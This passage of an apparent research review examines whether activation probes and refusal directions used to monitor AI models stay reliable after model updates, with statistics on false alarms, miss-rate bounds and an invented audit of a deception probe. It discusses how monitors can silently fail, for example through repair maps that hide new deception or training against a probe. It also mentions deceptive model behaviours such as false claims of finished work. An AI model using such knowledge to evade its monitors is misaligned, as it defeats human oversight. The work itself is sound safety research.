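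*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) reports much stronger transfer and attributes most of the variation to the text used to fit the map. A map fitted on ordinary questions recovered 54% of the effect of refusal steering. When the fitting data included prompts from the task, recovery rose to 102%, both within and across model families. A direction from Llama-3.2-1B recovered 101% of the effect on Llama-3.1-70B. A map fitted only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, transferred almost nothing. Random directions recovered at most 4%, so the effect is specific to the direction.

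The 102% is impressive in practice but may be weaker evidence of shared meaning than it seems. Researchers often define a refusal direction as the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. If the map h → hM + b fits both groups well, it sends each group's average in model A close to the same group's average in model B. The b cancels in the subtraction, so mapping A's refusal direction into B gives nearly the same result as computing the direction in B, whatever else the two models have in common.

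The map is still useful, since nobody has to label the prompts again. But the 54% from ordinary questions is more informative about whether the models already shared the representation. The study's intermediate result, 73–88% with prompts of the same kind from other datasets, suggests that fitting the map requires prompts from the same category but not the exact prompts.

### Whether convergence would solve the problem

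Some researchers expect these difficulties to shrink as models improve, because they think models that predict the same world well should arrive at similar descriptions of it. Huh and colleagues named this the platonic representation hypothesis in 2024. Chen and colleagues regard only a weaker version as plausible, in which good models share many features without necessarily learning the same representations. The evidence favours some convergence. Refusal directions work across model families and across a 70-fold difference in size, and a linear map recovers nearly half the variance between two Qwen generations even though their individual coordinates hardly correspond.

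Two models can share almost all of their geometry and still differ in the one feature an auditor needs. A high R² or CKA score doesn't rule this out, because losing a rare feature barely changes either score.

Even if the two models' representations converged perfectly, the auditor would still have to estimate the rotation between them, and data can determine that rotation only for the directions they activate. If the fitting text never activates the hacking feature, a map can send that feature's direction almost anywhere without fitting the text any worse. We would therefore expect the map fitted on mathematics problems to fail, as it did.

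There is also less reason to expect models to converge on some safety features than on features that represent the world. Chemistry and English grammar are the same for every developer, but each developer decides separately what its model should refuse, how it should describe itself and which governments it may criticise. Refusal of harmful requests has so far been fairly similar across model families, perhaps because developers have made similar decisions about it. But the copyright latent in GPT-OSS-20B controls a kind of refusal that the DeepSeek model doesn't share and wouldn't have learned by representing the world more accurately.

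## What a match can certify in a safety audit

A good match between a monitored feature and its counterpart in an updated model doesn't by itself show that the monitor still works. The evidence must concern that feature in particular, and the test must include the situations the monitor is meant for. Any repair to the monitor must not have hidden a change in the concept. If the monitor is meant to warn of the model's own actions, the model must also still use the feature.

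### One bad match among thousands

Suppose a layer has 10,000 features, and each has a correlation of 0.95 with its counterpart. If one correlation falls to 0.10, the average falls by (0.95 − 0.10)/10,000 = 0.000085, which is too little to notice. The percentage of correct matches can also hide a failure. If 99.9% are correct, ten are wrong, and the deception feature could be among them.

Shire and Kim found something similar in public releases. Between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, CKA stayed above 0.99 at every layer they examined, yet a frozen probe's false alarms roughly tripled. Checking the probe's ranking also worked poorly. Across 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer, a rule based on AUC caught only 1.9% of cases where the false-alarm rate had at least doubled or halved. Counting alarms on stored harmless prompts before and after the update caught 93.6% of these cases and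 wrongly flagged 11.4% of the others.

Aாdrop in false alarms doesn't necessarily mean a probe has improved, because it may also be catching fewer harmful prompts. When Mistral-7B-Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2, the frozen probe's false alarms fell by about 95%, but the share of harmful prompts it caught also fell, from 73.8% to 36.5%.

Totals can also hide failures on individual test cases. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* therefore counts the questions a model newly gets wrong separately from those it newly gets right. The same count would help with monitors. A probe that catches 900 of 1,000 deceptive responses both before and after an update may have lost 60 and gained 60 others. If the lost ones all involve sabotage, the unchanged total should not reassure an auditor.

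### What a clean result rules out

Suppose the transferred monitor makes no errors on n independent test cases. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5%, which is about 3/n. With 3,000 cases, the bound is about 0.1%, so a monitor that fails once in a thousand relevant cases could still pass. Over a million such cases, it would fail about 1,000 times.

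Rewording the same scenario doesn't produce independent cases. If the 3,000 cases are 30 paraphrases each of 100 scenarios, and all the paraphrases of a scenario succeed or fail together, the auditor effectively has 100 cases and a bound of about 3%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses six paraphrases of most questions but treats each question as one independent unit.

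The test cases also have to be relevant. If a deception monitor raises no alarms in 3,000 honest conversations, the auditor learns about its false alarms but not whether it still detects deception. Even two sets of harmless prompts can give different results. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, false alarms from Shire and Kim's frozen probe rose 17% on ordinary harmless prompts but more than doubled on harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

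A monitor that reads responses needs to be tested on responses. In a small check of 12 cases, *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* reports an AUC loss of 0.082 for probes that read the model's responses and 0.030 for those that read prompts. Deception is a property of the response, so a test on prompts alone could make a deception probe look more stable than it is.

### How small a change the test could detect

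A result of "no significant change" means little if the test could have missed a large change. Kaplan's study measures behaviour instead of internal features, but its method would also suit monitors.

Kaplan created drift of known strength by fine-tuning two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on 6,000 answers to medical questions. The share of subtly harmful answers, or "dose", ranged from 0% to 100%, while the questions and the amount of training stayed the same. The reference model was fine-tuned only on correct answers, so comparing against it separates the effect of the harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

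Each model version also answered every question twice. Both sets of answers came from the same weights, so any difference between them is noise. On questions about self-interest (whether the model seeks more resources or influence than its task needs), the 95% interval for this difference excluded zero for 2 of 40 versions, the number expected by chance.

The smallest drift that the test detects 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors. A measured difference must reach 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level, and the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger for the measured one to reach that threshold in 80% of repeats. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so detecting a drift half as large takes four times as many questions.

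Kaplan used 30 questions to measure self-interest and could detect a drift of about 3 percentage points in the Qwen model with step-by-step reasoning on. With reasoning off, or with Llama, the smallest detectable drift was 6.5 to 11 points. The smallest detectable drift in refusals of harmful requests, measured with 35 questions, was 11 to 23 points, so an auditor who found no change could have missed a ten-point fall.

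When a comparison shows no drift, Kaplan reports how large a drift could remain, using the smallest symmetric range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. For example, if the interval runs from −3 to +1 points, the drift could still be as large as 3 points in either direction. In a preliminary run on seven kinds of behaviour, two shifted clearly but the overall score did not move.

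An auditor could calibrate a test of an internal monitor in the same way, by fine-tuning copies of the model with known amounts of the monitored behaviour and finding the smallest amount at which the test reports a problem.

### Repairs that absorb a change of concept

The affine maps that restored stale probes without labels can also hide a real change in what the model is doing, because fitting them treats every difference between the two models' activations as an error to remove.

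Suppose the old model answered 900 of 1,000 prompts honestly and deceived on 100, and the updated model also deceives on 50 of the 900. On those 50 prompts, the map is trained to predict the old model's activations from when it answered honestly. The new activations still contain much information about the prompt, so a flexible map may be able to use it to predict the old activations. If it does, the repaired probe labels all 50 answers honest, so it misses every new deception even though its scores agree perfectly with the old ones.

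Smaller changes to a concept are also plausible. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues) argues that a fine-tuned model largely keeps the original model's features but activates them in different contexts or at different strengths. A map fitted on prompts where those features activate as before would not reveal this.

Labelled cases are the remedy, but old labels may no longer apply after an update. "Asks for help with a cyberattack" describes the prompt, so it stays true, but "deceptive" describes a response, so someone has to label the new model's responses. The auditor must also avoid using the final test cases to fit the map or choose the threshold, or the results will look better than they should.

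More unlabelled data can't replace the labels. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) proves this for the related problem of correcting a model's confidence scores using only unlabelled inputs and a fixed probe. Two populations can look identical even though the share of correct answers at a given score is √δ above some value in one and √δ below it in the other. Any correction that depends only on the score then has an avoidable error of at least δ in at least one of them. For instance, if the share could be either 0.3 or 0.7, the safest guess is 0.5, which has a squared error of 0.04 in both cases.

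Dingeto similarly distinguishes correcting how a probe reads a representation from ensuring that the model stores the right content. Realignment corrects only the probe's reading, and sometimes does so badly. In Shire and Kim's experiments, the probes still ranked prompts well after realignment, but the false-alarm rate was off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 comparisons with a linear map and in 13 of 27 with a Procrustes map.

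Choosing a new threshold using stored harmless prompts brought the unaligned probe's false alarms back to within 4% of the target rate in all nine cases tested, but detection didn't always recover. In the update with the worst false alarms, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts originally and 35.1% with the new threshold.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* found that training a model against a fixed monitor can also make that monitor's readings unreliable, so an auditor should ask whether the developer has trained the model this way.

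### Readable but unused

A probe can recover information that has no influence on the model's output. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared probes with the models' answers in six open base models and their post-trained versions. When the task was to judge whether statements containing negations were true, the probes were almost perfect in every model. Several of the base models gave answers that didn't reflect the information the probes recovered, and post-training corrected those answers.

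On another task, post-training made the models' answers worse on average. Laubrock asked the models whether German texts came from a human or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers separated them poorly and often ranked them in reverse.

Laubrock then added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments about news texts to a model's fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook material but became inverted on chat messages. Probes reading the texts changed little, so an auditor who checked only those probes would have missed the change in behaviour.

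Reinforcement learning can also change a model's outputs without a detectable change in what probes can decode. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through 2,400 steps of training on code. Its output accuracy on a recall task fell from 0.590 to 0.510, while newly fitted probes showed no trend. According to the paper, the lack of a trend doesn't prove that the stored information stayed constant.

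A nearly perfect match between directions doesn't establish how strongly either one is linked to what the model says. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probe directions from three stages of post-training had cosines of at least 0.998 with one another, but only 0.72 with the base model's direction in the smaller of two models. Post-training strengthened the readable signal more than the link between that signal and what the model said about being under evaluation.

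A feature that seems unused may also matter under different settings. Kaplan's Qwen model was trained on data in which 75% of the answers were harmful. With reasoning on, it gave aligned answers about self-interest almost as often as the reference model, although its internal readings had clearly moved. With reasoning off, its rate of aligned answers was 30 points below the reference model's. An auditor who ran an ablation test only with reasoning on might dismiss an internal change that matters when an operator turns reasoning off to save money.

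### An imagined audit of a deception probe

The following audit and its figures are invented. A company fine-tunes its assistant for customer service. Before the update, a probe on the assistant's responses caught 85% of deceptive ones and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. The auditor has both checkpoints, 20,000 unlabelled conversations and two separate sets of labelled responses from the new model, one for choosing a repair and the other for the final test.

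1. **Keep the original index as the baseline.** The auditor runs the old probe unchanged on the first labelled set. It catches 78% of deceptive responses but now raises false alarms on 6% of honest ones. Activation matching leaves nearly all the coordinates in place, so there is no reason to reorder them.
2. **Measure the drift.** With a new threshold that brings false alarms back to 1%, the probe catches only 52%. Two fresh samples from the old model differ by 2 points, so noise can't explain the fall from 85%.
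3. **Fit the least flexible map that works.** The auditor decides beforehand that a repair must reach 80% detection at 1% false alarms. A rotation fitted on the unlabelled conversations reaches 68%. An affine map that may stretch or skew only 32 directions reaches 81%, and an unrestricted one 82%. The auditor keeps the restricted map, because it has less freedom to hide a change.
4. **Compare with shuffled and random controls.** Maps fitted on shuffled pairs of activations catch 2% of deceptive responses, and random rotations catch 1%. The successful map therefore depends on a real correspondence between the models.
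5. **Test on new labelled cases.** The auditor fixes the map and threshold and only then opens the second set. It contains 400 deceptive responses from independent scenarios, divided equally among four kinds of deception chosen in advance, and 3,000 honest responses. The probe catches 320 of the 400 and raises 30 false alarms.
6. **Intervene.** On a set of scenarios that tempt the model to deceive, removing the probe's direction from the old model lowered the share of deceptive responses from 60% to 30%. Removing the mapped direction from the new model lowers it from 60% to 52%, and removing random directions lowers it to 58%. The direction now has little effect of its own.
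7. **Report a scope and an error bound.** The overall miss rate is 20%, with a 95% upper bound of 24%. The separate results are more useful:

| Kind of deception | Missed, out of 100 | 95% upper bound on miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| False statements of fact | 12 | 19% |
| Invented sources | 13 | 20% |
| Concealed mistakes | 14 | 21% |
| False claims of finished work | 41 | 50% |

The auditor approves the probe as a detector for the first three kinds, in this checkpoint, for customer-service conversations with the tested reasoning setting. The false-alarm rate is 1%, with an upper bound of 1.4%. The auditor excludes false claims of finished work from the approval and notes in the report that the probe is weak evidence about what causes the model to deceive. Each bound separately holds with 95% confidence. To have 95% confidence in all four miss-rate bounds at once, the auditor would calculate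 each at 98.75% confidence.

The company still has to decide whether these error rates are good enough. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, a million responses contain 100 deceptive ones. The probe would catch about 80 of them and raise roughly 10,000 false alarms, so the responses it flags need a second check.

### Carrying a probe over or retraining it

The company could instead discard the old probe and train a new one on labelled responses from the updated model. The case for this is strong because retraining doesn't assume that the old feature has a counterpart, works across architectures, and doesn't require the old checkpoint. The updated model usually still contains the information, as Duan's retrained probes showed, and new probes could detect harmfulness and dishonesty even in models that developers had trained against probes.

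The updated model may even be easier to probe. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) found that post-training lowered the error of truth probes in two sizes of the OLMo-3 model, regardless of the number of labels. An old probe would probably gain little from that improvement if it were transferred using a map that reproduces the base model's activations.

Carrying the probe over makes most sense when labelled examples are rare. A developer may have collected thousands of deceptive responses for the original probe but have only 400 from the new model. Training a new probe on 200 of them leaves 200 for testing, and even a perfect score gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the miss rate. If all 400 are available for testing, a perfect score lowers that bound to 0.75%. The auditor can also compare readings from before and after the update more easily, because the same probe produced both.

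Another reason to keep the old probe when testing whether a feature has kept its meaning is that a new probe finds whatever separates the new labels. It might detect an evasive tone, whereas the old probe detected a conflict between the information the model had encoded and its output. High accuracy shows that the labelled classes are still separable, but not that the same feature separates them.

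Some probes may need less repair after a model update. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* reports that standard frozen probes lost roughly 8 to 10 points of AUC when Qwen2.5-3B was fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests, while anchored probes lost less than 5 on average. A developer who expects frequent updates could use anchored probes from the start.

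For a monitor in service, retraining the probe is the better default when there are enough new labels, because users need a detector that works, whether or not it is derived from the old one. A retrained probe and one transferred with a label-free map both need the same independent test on new labelled cases, so the map saves only the training labels. Running both probes for a while is also useful, because responses on which they disagree may show where the concept has changed and are good candidates for human review.

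### Current practice

Researchers who have tested frozen monitors give similar advice. Duan recommends rechecking monitors by default after any fine-tuning. Shire and Kim recommend measuring the false-alarm rate at the threshold in use after every update, even small ones, and cite an anonymous paper that independently recommends the same. In Shire and Kim's fine-tuning experiments, the false-alarm rate was furthest off target after 25 training steps, and closer to it after 100 and 400.

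Many safety audits of fine-tuned models test behaviour instead of internal features. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) provides software that averages a model's refusal rates on harmful requests over seven benchmarks. The software separately reports refusals of harmless requests that sound alarming, so a model can't raise its safety score by refusing them. Seth and colleagues warn against treating a higher average alone as certification. Behavioural tests like this can show that refusals have weakened, but not whether an internal monitor still works.

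Anthropic's benchmark run on Fable 5 provides more direct evidence. The safeguards missed 3 of 410 episodes, so if the episodes were independent, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 1.9% for tasks like those in the benchmark. The run tested Fable 5 itself, so the result doesn't depend on matching any feature to an earlier model. But it covers the safeguards as a whole, so it doesn't give the probe's own error rate, and applying the bound to Fable 5.1 or 5.2 would require a new test.
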